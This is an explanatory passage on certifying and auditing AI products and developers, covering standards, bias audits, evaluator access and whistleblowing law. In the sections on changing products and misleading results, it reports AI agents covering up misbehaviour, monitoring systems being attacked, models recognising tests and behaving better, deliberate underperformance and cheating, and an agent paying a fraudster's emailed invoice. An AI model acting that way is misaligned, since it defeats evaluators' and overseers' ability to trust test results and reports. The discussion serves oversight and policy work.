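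How the standards are written also matters, because private organisations are setting the details of requirements that protect people's rights. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make that work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An applicant rejected by a hiring tool has an interest in knowing whether the committee chose a bias limit of 80% or 60%, and who argued for each.

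General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no harmonised standards. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission instead points companies to a code of practice, which helps them show compliance but does not give them a presumption of compliance.

### Finding enough notified bodies

An organisation that wants to become a notified body under the Act must apply to its national authority and specify which systems it is competent to assess. The 2026 amendments added a list of codes for this. Some codes refer to a kind of product, some to a kind of biometric system, and others to the underlying technology. A body that wants to assess tumour-detection software would apply for the medical device code and the code for systems that process images and video. AI agents come under a code for emerging technologies.

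The codes should prevent a notified body with expertise only in lifts from certifying face recognition. They also make the number of notified bodies a poor measure of capacity, because ten bodies with the same code cannot help a manufacturer that needs a different one.

Existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices can fill part of the gap by assessing the AI in those products, provided the authorities have already checked their independence and competence against certain conditions in the AI Act. They must still apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products begin. To speed up designation, the amendments allow a single application where the product law provides for one, and a body that works under several product laws has to apply only once.

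### ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify a product

The AI certificate that companies outside this system are most likely to advertise is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a German consultancy's guide, describes it as the standard for AI management systems. The standard applies to organisations that develop or use AI. A certificate shows that an organisation has suitable procedures for managing AI and follows them, but not that any of its AI products is accurate, fair or safe.

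To get a certificate, a company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks of its AI, and works through a list of 38 controls, giving reasons for any it leaves out. An outside certifier first reviews the documents, then visits to check whether staff do what the documents describe. The certifier returns at least once a year, and the company must renew the certificate after three years.

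Suppose the maker of the tumour-detection software sets a target of finding 75% of tumours, records its reasons, tests each version against that target and investigates complaints. The company might well earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, even though the software would fail a product standard that required 90%. The certifier would ask how the company chose its target and whether it ran its tests, but would not need to run 500 scans through the software.

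The same caution applies to the largest AI companies, such as Anthropic, which announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is some evidence of orderly management but not of how a particular Claude model will behave.

Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. It was published in July 2025, more than a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certificates were issued before certifiers had a finished AI-specific standard to meet. Under the two standards, an accreditation body checks the certifier, the certifier checks the company's procedures, and the company checks the product.

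An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company the presumption of compliance that EN 18286 gives under the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard. A seller is therefore wrong to offer the certificate as proof of "AI Act compliance". The two standards do overlap, so a company that already has the certificate should find EN 18286 easier to meet.

### CertifAIEd, AIUC-1 and AI Verify

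IEEE, whose 2019 guideline called for an independent international body to check AI products, now runs its own scheme, CertifAIEd, which covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor trained and authorised by IEEE examines the product, and a separate certifier reviews the findings before issuing a certificate. This follows the division of labour that Cihon and colleagues describe. IEEE also issues CertifAIEd certificates to individual professionals, so a company that mentions CertifAIEd may have a certified product or only a certified employee.

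AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering customers and issuing refunds. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup that also arranges insurance for agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor reviews the applicant's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every three months.

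Frequent testing suits agents, which can change with every update to the model behind them. The link to insurance is relevant to Edelman's proposal to make certifiers liable for their mistakes, because an insurer that has to pay when a certified agent causes a loss has a financial reason to refuse bad agents. But insurance pays only for losses that somebody claims, so it may do little about harms that nobody notices, such as an agent being slightly less helpful to older customers.

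Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework that issues no certificates. The government launched it in 2022 and made the software public in 2023. A company uses it to test its own system for qualities such as fairness and robustness, answers questions about its procedures, and receives a report. AI Verify sets no pass mark. A test of the hiring tool could show that 30% of younger applicants pass and 12% of older ones do, and the company or its customers would decide whether that is acceptable.

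| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | An organisation's management of AI | An outside certifier, ideally accredited | Three-year certificate with yearly surveillance |
| **IEEE CertifAIEd** | A product, or a person's knowledge | For products, an authorised assessor and a separate certifier | Certificate and mark |
| **AIUC-1** | An AI agent and the safeguards around it | An outside auditor and technical testers | One-year certificate with quarterly tests |
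| **AI Verify** | A system and the procedures behind it | Normally the company itself | Test report, no certificate |

The number of certificates issued is a poor measure of how much AI has been checked. AI Verify issues none by design, however many companies use its tests. Many separate certifiers issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and a single certificate may cover a whole multinational or one small department. Adding these to IEEE's and AIUC-1's product certificates would mix certifications of procedures with certifications of products. Buyers learn more by reading an individual certificate, which should name the product or department covered, the version of the standard, and the expiry date.

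### Illinois will audit the developers

None of these voluntary schemes requires a frontier developer to admit outside auditors. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

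In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not require audits.

In the Illinois audit, the auditor examines the developer as a company, whereas a product certifier tests one version of one product and decides whether it may carry the certificate. SB 315 does not require developers to hold a certificate before releasing a model. A developer that releases a model every few months will release several between audits.

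An audit of the company can cover things that product certification usually misses, because a certifier sees the model that the maker submits for sale. An auditor with enough access could also ask about models that the company runs only for its own staff, or about a safety test that managers cancelled. The value of such an audit depends on its criteria. If auditors measure a developer against a safety plan it wrote itself, a company with a vague plan will find it easy to pass, while one that made precise promises may fail. Auditors should therefore report how demanding the plan is, as well as whether the company kept to it.

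### The White House accord

The commitment to an outside auditor or evaluator in the September 2026 White House accord is not legally binding, though a company that breaks it may be embarrassed.

An evaluation need not have a pass mark, so a company could keep a promise to have its AI evaluated by paying for some tests without anyone judging whether the results were good enough. Certification needs a standard set before the examination starts and a certifier willing to refuse products that don't meet it.

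A voluntary commitment can still be useful because it lets companies and evaluators try out ways of sharing access before a law prescribes them. It can also give auditors experience that Illinois will need by 2028. But the accord leaves the companies free to stop sharing access.

### Should evaluators need a licence?

Congress is debating whether AI evaluators should need a government licence. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

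A licence for evaluators would work much like accreditation, except that evaluating without one would be illegal. It would not certify any AI model. The case for licensing is that a developer could otherwise hire the cheapest or most lenient evaluator and call the result independent. The regulator could also revoke licences, and evaluators who expect to be rechecked have more reason to be accurate.

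The main argument against licensing evaluators is that few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some are small non-profits or university groups that might struggle with a long application. A strict licence could leave the work to a handful of large audit firms that know more about procedures than about AI. It would also let a government exclude an evaluator it was hostile to. A compromise would be to license only evaluators whose reports count towards a legal duty, and leave everyone else free to test models and publish what they find.

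The power to act on a bad result matters at least as much as the licence. A product that needs a certificate before sale stays off the market until its maker shows that it complies. Anthropic's draft would instead put the burden of proof on the government, which could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An evaluator's finding that a model is dangerous would not by itself stop its release.

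The draft would also override some state laws. After criticism, Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Until it does, it is unclear whether the Illinois audits would continue.

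## What makes AI products hard to certify

Even an honest, well-paid and licensed evaluator has to know what to measure. An inspector can load a lift with weights and be fairly sure how it will behave next month, because a lift has one purpose and rarely changes. A chatbot has many purposes and changes often, and a hiring tool may change every time its maker retrains it.

### Turning fairness into a pass mark

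Most AI ethics guidelines include fairness as a principle, but a certifier needs a numerical measure of it. Fairness has several reasonable definitions, and a tool can meet one while failing another.

A hypothetical hiring tool screens 100 men and 100 women, of whom 40 men and 60 women are qualified for the job. The standard requires the pass rate for each sex to be at least 80% of the rate for the other.

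| | Men | Women | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 36 of 40 | 38 of 60 | |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 4 of 60 | 2 of 40 | |
| **Pass rate among all applicants** | 40% | 40% | **100%** |
| **Pass rate among qualified applicants** | 90% | 63% | **70%** |

The tool scores perfectly if the standard compares all applicants but fails if it compares only qualified ones. The maker could adjust the tool so that 54 of the 60 qualified women pass, matching the 90% rate for qualified men. But then 56 women pass in all, against 40 men, and the tool fails the comparison of all applicants because 40 is only 71% of 56.

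The conflict comes from arithmetic. If a share *q* of a group is qualified, and the tool passes a fraction *t* of its qualified members and *f* of the others, the group's overall pass rate is

*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

If a tool passes qualified men and women at the same rate, and unqualified men and women at the same lower rate, the group with a larger share of qualified members must have the higher overall pass rate. To equalize both the overall pass rate and the pass rate among qualified people, the tool would have to treat unqualified men and women differently. For example, it could pass 54 qualified women and no unqualified women, but it would then have to pass 18 of the 60 unqualified men along with 36 qualified men.

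Standards that allow some inequality are easier to meet. If 44 qualified women and 2 unqualified ones pass, the tool scores 87% on the first measure and 81% on the second, so it meets both 80% limits. A tool that never passes an unqualified applicant can meet both limits only if the smaller of the two groups' qualified shares is at least 64% of the larger (0.8 × 0.8). In this example it is 67%, just above that minimum.

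I think the people who write a standard should choose the measure for each use and explain why. The second measure seems fairer to applicants, but it requires someone to decide who is qualified, while the first needs only a count. If that judgement comes from past hiring decisions, it may repeat their bias. I would prefer the second measure where there is a trustworthy check of qualifications, such as a licensing exam, and would have the certifier publish both figures either way.

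### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, and penalties start at $500 for a first violation, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains.

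The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and sex, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The tool in the table would score a perfect 1 for both sexes. The audit need not cover age, so a tool that passes 30% of younger applicants and 12% of equally qualified older ones could also have excellent published figures.

The law sets no pass mark. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), it does not require employers to act on a disparity that an audit reveals. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer might conclude that it doesn't because recruiters make the real decisions and the software only helps. Only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

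In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it. Neither the investigators nor a job applicant could tell which. Employers with poor figures have a reason to decide that they are not covered, so the tools with published audits may well have better figures than the typical tool.

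DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city agency's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations. The agency had reviewed the same companies and found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The sample is small, and the violations are only potential ones.

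The agency also relied too much on complaints and handled them badly. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her can't complain about it. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt list limited proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of the bias audits among the main findings. They say the agency has committed to adopting most of the recommendations, though this is so far only a promise.

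Even a diligent agency would be enforcing a vague duty. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify whether auditors should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how they get access to the algorithm, or what evidence they should collect. If a tool scores men and women equally but recruiters skip over high-scoring women, an audit of the tool alone will miss the problem. Several companies may also share responsibility for the result, as *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) discusses. One company may train the model, another may build the tool, and the employer may set the score that applicants need.

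For *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits made under the law and built software to automate them. They reported problems with the reliability of the data, the choice of metrics and the range of demographic groups. They work for a company that sells such audits, so they stand to gain from broader ones, but the missing age category suggests they are right about the demographic groups.

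New York's law left out things that certification normally includes, above all a pass mark, so its record is weak evidence against compulsory audits in general. Its worst flaw is probably the easiest to fix, by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses such a tool. Silence would then itself be a violation, and an investigator could check an employer's statement against the software company's customer list.

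### Products that change after the test

A certificate for an AI product can end up covering a version that is no longer in use, even if nobody rewrites the product. Suppose an airline's customer-service agent passes its certification tests in January, when it can only answer questions. In March the airline lets it issue refunds. In May the model's supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one, and in June the airline gives the agent new policy documents.

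The usual solution is to certify one version of a product for one use. The certificate would name the model, the tools the agent can use, the data it draws on and the job it does. The certifier can also record a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if any number in the file is altered. A buyer who runs the model on her own computers can recompute the code and compare it with the recorded one, which guards against a maker who submits one model and sells another. This helps less when the model runs on the maker's servers, because the buyer never sees the file.

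A rule that every new version must be fully tested soon becomes impossible to follow. If the maker updates a product every two weeks and a full test takes three, a year's updates need 78 weeks of testing. Certifiers could run a short automatic test on small updates and save the full one for large changes, such as a new tool. But small changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose older applicants pass at 90% of the rate for younger ones, and this ratio falls by two percentage points with each update. After six updates it is 78%, below an 80% limit. The certifier should therefore compare each update with the standard and with the version that first passed, not just with the previous update.

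A certificate can also state in advance which later versions it covers. Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work did something similar. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's argument covered two named models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and extended to future models within a specified scope. This saves a lot of repeated work, provided that someone other than the maker decides whether a new model is within that scope.

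Expiry dates are simpler than version rules, and they also account for changes outside the product. Tumour-detection software, for example, may get worse because the hospital bought new scanners. But an expiry date only limits how old the evidence can get, not how much the product can change. Under New York's one-year rule, a company that retrains its tool every month could be using the eleventh new version since the audit.

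Continuous monitoring should catch more problems. The maker or certifier keeps measuring the product in use and suspends the certificate if the results get too bad. For a hiring tool, this means counting how many applicants pass each month by age, sex and race, which many applicants would rather not disclose. Small employers may also have too few applicants to tell whether the tool has changed. If 3 of 10 older applicants pass one month and 1 of 10 the next, the drop may easily be chance.

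Monitoring software can fail too. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, had a similar result. METR also warned that month that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. A certifier of AI agents would therefore have to test the monitoring as well as the product, and keep the records where the agent can't alter them.

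### Models without a fixed use

The tumour software has one job, so a committee can write a test for it. The model behind a chatbot may help with both poetry and tax returns, and its maker can't list everything people will ask of it. Agents make the problem worse. If a customer can switch each of ten tools on or off, there are 1,024 possible combinations (2¹⁰). An agent that is safe with email alone and safe with a payment tool alone may not be safe with both, because a fraudster could email it a convincing invoice and it might pay.

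The most practical approach is to certify the application, not the general model. A hospital's appointment assistant has a definite purpose, a known set of tools and users whom a tester can imitate, even if the underlying model can do many other things. The model itself still needs tests for dangers that matter whatever the use, such as help with making weapons. Passing those tests would not make the model suitable for any particular job, and its maker shouldn't advertise it as if it did.

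This leaves out people who use the general model directly. A manager who pastes fifty CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five has turned it into a hiring tool that no certifier has seen. The duty has to fall on her, as the employer, because only she knows about this use.

### When good results mislead

Accurate test results can still be misleading about how a product will perform in use. The tumour software from the earlier example found 184 of 200 tumours and wrongly flagged 24 of 300 healthy scans, so 88% of the scans it flagged showed a tumour. Suppose a clinic then uses it to screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a tumour. At the same error rates, the software finds 92 of them and also flags 792 healthy people, so only about 10% of its alarms are real. The share is lower because tumours are much rarer among the clinic's patients than they were in the test. Doctors who see about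 nine false alarms for every real one may stop paying attention to them.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out. A certifier who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If people use the product a million times a day, it could still fail nearly 1,000 times daily.

Unlike X-ray software, advanced models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A model may do this without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect an inspection. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the concern that such awareness could weaken the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

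An AI agent that can tell when it is being tested could pass certification and still break its rules too often in use. For example, an agent might break its rules in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will break the rules in only 1% of the certifier's trials (0.2 × 5%) and so meet a limit of 2%. Running more trials of the same kind doesn't help, because the agent will still recognise 80% of them.

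Evaluators can make tests more realistic, take tasks from real use, and look for signs that the model is holding back. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 during its evaluation of the model. The review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

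Reading a model's reasoning and using a checklist both depend on the developer. The first works only if the model writes its reasoning down, and OpenAI's Astra reportedly made those steps less visible. The second works only if the developer answers accurately. Records of what the model does after release are better evidence, so I think a first certificate for an advanced agent should last a short time and cover few users.

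### The cost for small firms

Much of the cost of an assessment is fixed. Testers need about as many scans to examine a start-up's tumour software as a multinational's. If the full process costs $100,000, that is 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 million a year and 0.01% for one that earns $1 billion. The large company can also spread the cost over more customers and employ staff just to prepare applications. Certification may therefore exclude small companies, including some whose products are better than those of their larger competitors.

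Lower fees would help small firms, and the EU's AI Act provides for them, but somebody has to cover the difference. If the certifier does, it has a reason to do less work for small clients. The auditors in Gujarat seem to have skipped measurements when fees did not cover the cost. It would be safer to pay certifiers the full fee from a fund to which large companies contribute more.

Reusing evidence across products also makes certification easier. If twenty small companies build medical assistants on one model, the certifier can test that model's general weaknesses once and then examine only what each company has added.

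### What outside assessors of frontier developers can see

A certifier can learn a lot about a hiring tool by feeding it applications. But she needs internal records to assess a frontier developer, and the developer may not let her publish what she finds in them.

METR faced this problem when it studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. According to METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic provided figures on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly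 Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. But METR reported that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and tell readers where those conclusions depended on redacted material.

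Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who conceded that the redactions make it harder for others to "check METR's work" but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a road map" for going faster. Brinsa notes that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

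Anthropic has a good safety reason for its redactions, because publishing a method that doubled the speed of research would spread the acceleration that worries people. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outsiders can't tell which motive explains a given redaction.

METR criticised the company despite the redactions. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It judged that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it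 plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence.

Evaluators' terms of access have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices in October and let them use internal tools, but kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that such access lets evaluators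 share reasoned conclusions about information that would help malicious actors if it were public. The October arrangement is separate from the acceleration study.

METR avoids TRUSTe's conflict of interest by taking no payment from the companies it assesses, although it does accept free use of their models. It can afford to refuse payment because donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, an amount few certifiers could raise.

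A product can be certified on evidence its buyers never see. A hospital that buys certified software doesn't see the 500 test scans and relies on the certifier's judgement. It has some reason to, because an accreditation body checks the certifier. No equivalent body checks METR for its readers. A government agency with the same access as METR could repeat the analysis and keep the confidential material secret. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Either would be a better check than asking the company to publish everything, which it will not do.

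### Certifying the developer's process instead

A developer's testing process usually changes more slowly than its models, so the process may be easier to certify. Companies can already get ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for how they manage AI. Rules about the process can also apply from the first day of training. In January 2025 METR argued that testing models just before release is inadequate because they can be dangerous before public deployment. A product certificate required only for sale would come too late for a model that the company's own staff had used for months.

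A well-known drawback of certifying a developer's procedures is that a company can follow good procedures and still make a bad product. A certifier can reduce this risk by also fully testing a few updates that it picks itself. Suppose a developer releases 50 updates a year, of which 10 break the standard. If the certifier tests 5 at random, it has about a 69% chance of testing at least one of the bad ones. If only one update is bad, the chance falls to 10%. Because random checks can expose a careless developer but will probably miss a single mistake, the certifier should also test every update that gives the product new powers, such as the ability to issue refunds.

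Auditors can combine the two approaches in one audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) does this for New York's bias law, with criteria that cover a tool's effect on different groups, the company's governance and its risk assessment. The law requires only the first. Under the wider criteria, an auditor could fail a company whose figures were acceptable on the day of the audit if nobody was responsible for rechecking them after the next update.

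## How whistleblowing and certification depend on each other

A certifier works mostly with documents, test results and a copy of the product, all provided by the maker. Repeating a measurement will expose many honest mistakes, but a maker that wants to deceive the certifier can prepare for the checks it expects. The maker's staff are usually best placed to reveal such deception, though sometimes its customers are.

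### Sixteen drug codes

eClinicalWorks sells software in which doctors keep patients' records. The US government paid healthcare providers to use certified software of this kind. To get a certificate, a vendor had to vouch for its product and pass tests run by an accredited certifier. One requirement was that the software could retrieve any standard drug code from a complete database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the government alleged that eClinicalWorks had simply typed the 16 codes needed for the test into the program.

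The government also alleged that the software did not always check reliably for dangerous drug combinations. The company settled for $155 million in May 2017, as JD Supra reported, and no court found it liable.

The certifier could probably have caught this trick by choosing new codes at random for each test, but testers can only guard against tricks they think of. The whistleblower, Brendan Delaney, who received about $30 million, had been a software technician for a New York City agency, not for eClinicalWorks. Laws that protect only a developer's employees would not cover someone in his position.

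### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy

A longer case involves Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian maker of generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines. To sell its drugs in the United States, Ranbaxy needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That approval is a licence, not a certificate, but the FDA relied on Ranbaxy's test data much as a certifier relies on a maker's.

*Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) describes the case of Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy director. In 2004 he investigated the data behind the company's pending and approved drug applications. He later alleged systemic fraud in a legal complaint, according to Citeline's *Blowing The Whistle On Ranbaxy*. Thakur left the company in 2005 and alerted the FDA. In 2007 he sued Ranbaxy on the US government's behalf.

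In 2008 the FDA barred about 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs from the American market after finding manufacturing deficiencies at its Indian plants, Business Standard reports. A year later the agency accused the company of falsifying data and test results, and stopped reviewing drugs made at a plant in northern India.

On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts, including selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and making false statements to the government (Eban, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*, 2013). Ranbaxy agreed to pay $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million in a civil settlement (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). The federal government's share of the settlement was about $231.8 million, and Thakur received $48.6 million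 of that share, or 21%, according to RTTNews.

Thakur's evidence was not the only reason for the penalties, because FDA inspectors also found manufacturing problems at the plants. But an inspector can't easily tell from a clean set of results that somebody invented them. Thakur's job gave him access to both the company's records and what it had told regulators, so he could compare them. He also knew the people at the company, where executives "bragged about who had most artfully deceived regulators", as Eban wrote in a passage that Knight Science Journalism quotes.

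The fraud took a long time to stop after Thakur exposed it. The plea came almost nine years after his meeting, and the civil settlement covered claims made as late as September 2010, about three years after he sued. His suit stayed sealed until the day of the plea, so patients and pharmacists could not learn from it before then.

### Suing over a false certification

Thakur and Delaney both sued under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against suppliers who were cheating the army. The Justice Department can take over a whistleblower's suit, as it did with Delaney's. A company found liable pays three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim for government money. A company can be liable if it knew the claim was false, avoided finding out, or was reckless about the truth, even if it didn't intend to defraud anyone.

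A false certification is a company's statement to the government that it complies with a requirement when it does not. The company may make the statement expressly, by signing a form. Courts long disagreed about whether a company also makes a false certification merely by billing the government without mentioning the breach.

The Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) settled part of that question. Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, was treated at a mental health clinic and died of a seizure at 17, after a bad reaction to a drug the clinic had prescribed. A counsellor at the clinic then told her parents that few of its staff were licensed. Only one of the five people who had treated her had a licence. The clinic had billed Medicaid, a public health programme, using codes for services such as individual therapy. Her parents sued under the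 Act, relying on what the counsellor had told them.

The Court unanimously held that a company can be liable for staying silent, at least where two conditions hold:

1. The claim does more than ask for payment. It also makes specific representations about the goods or services.
2. The company fails to disclose that it has broken a material requirement, and the omission turns those representations into misleading half-truths.

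A billing code for therapy suggests that a qualified therapist provided it, so the clinic's bills met the first condition. Lower courts have since struggled with whether a claim can succeed without meeting both conditions, according to Bradley's *A Decade Later, Escobar Is Still Shaping FCA Cases* (2026).

A requirement is material if breaking it would be likely to affect the government's decision to pay. The Court called this standard "demanding". A requirement isn't material just because the contract calls it a condition of payment, or because the government would have had the right to refuse payment. Minor breaches do not count. If the government knew about a breach and paid in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

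In the Court's examples, a supplier of guns that don't shoot has broken a material requirement even if the contract never says the guns must shoot, but a health contractor that ignores a clause requiring American-made staplers probably has not.

Mann, in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud*, thought the clinic's owner had a strong chance of winning when the case went back to the lower court, because Massachusetts had investigated and required only a nominal fine and better training. But the owner lost at least the first stage in November 2016, when the appeal court let the parents' suit proceed, according to Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016). The materiality test also applies to express certifications, at least in the appeal court covering New York, according to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Reinforces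 the Relator’s Burden to Plead Materiality*. A whistleblower there who can produce a signed false statement must still show that it mattered.

### Software and AI suppliers

The government already uses the False Claims Act against technology companies that misstate their cybersecurity. It recovered $52 million from nine such settlements in a year (McLean, 2026, *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory*). One was with a genomics company that had sold agencies vulnerable sequencing systems for seven years (HaystackID, *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*). A whistleblower's suit led to another settlement, for $8.4 million, over a defence contractor's alleged failure to meet required security standards (Mayer Brown, 2026).

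AI products have no comparable record yet. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) summarises settlements of $2 million or more from the first half of 2026 and describes none as concerning what an AI product can do. Fina and Suzor (2025), in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, expect such cases because the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between the 2022 and 2023 financial years. Their law firm represents whistleblowers, so they have an interest in that forecast, but they acknowledge that these cases would be difficult. A supplier can argue that a bias emerged on its own and that nobody knew about it. An agency that buys experimental technology may have accepted some errors, which makes any one error less material. And if the model keeps retraining, the version the government paid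 for may no longer exist by the time of trial.

Certification can help with all three difficulties. Suppose a veterans' hospital buys tumour-detection software under a contract that requires a certified detection rate of at least 90%. The maker has a certificate for a version that found 92% of tumours, but it delivers a cheaper version that finds 75% and describes it on invoices as the certified one. An engineer who has seen the internal results can identify the false statement, the version and the size of the shortfall. If the certifier recorded a hash of the version it tested, a court can check whether the hospital received that version. The breach is very likely material, because the hospital bought the software to find tumours. The engineer's case would weaken if the hospital had known about the 75% rate and kept paying.

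Without the certificate, the contract might promise only "advanced AI detection", and the engineer would struggle to show that 75% made this false.

The False Claims Act applies only where federal money is involved. It can cover sales to private buyers, as it did with eClinicalWorks, whose customers claimed federal incentive payments. It would not help an applicant rejected by a private employer's hiring tool.

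Its future is also uncertain, because companies argue that the constitution does not let private people bring whistleblower suits. These suits accounted for over $5.3 billion of the record $6.8 billion the government recovered in the 2025 financial year, according to Bloomberg's *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025* (2026). On 1 September 2026 a federal appeal court rejected one version of the companies' argument and sent two others back to the trial judge. Similar challenges are pending in two more appeal courts (Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*).

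### What a standard gives a worker

An engineer can make a much better report about a hiring tool if its certificate sets a measurable standard. Instead of offering the opinion that the tool "seems unfair to older people", she can tell the regulator that the certificate requires older applicants to pass at 80% of the rate for younger ones, that the figure for the current version is 40%, and that the company has the data. The regulator then knows what to ask for, and the engineer can judge more easily whether her belief is reasonable.

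Like a certification standard, a published safety commitment can give workers a specific requirement to check their company's conduct against. A worker who knows that her company skipped a test it had promised doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, and she may already have a violation to report under SB 53.

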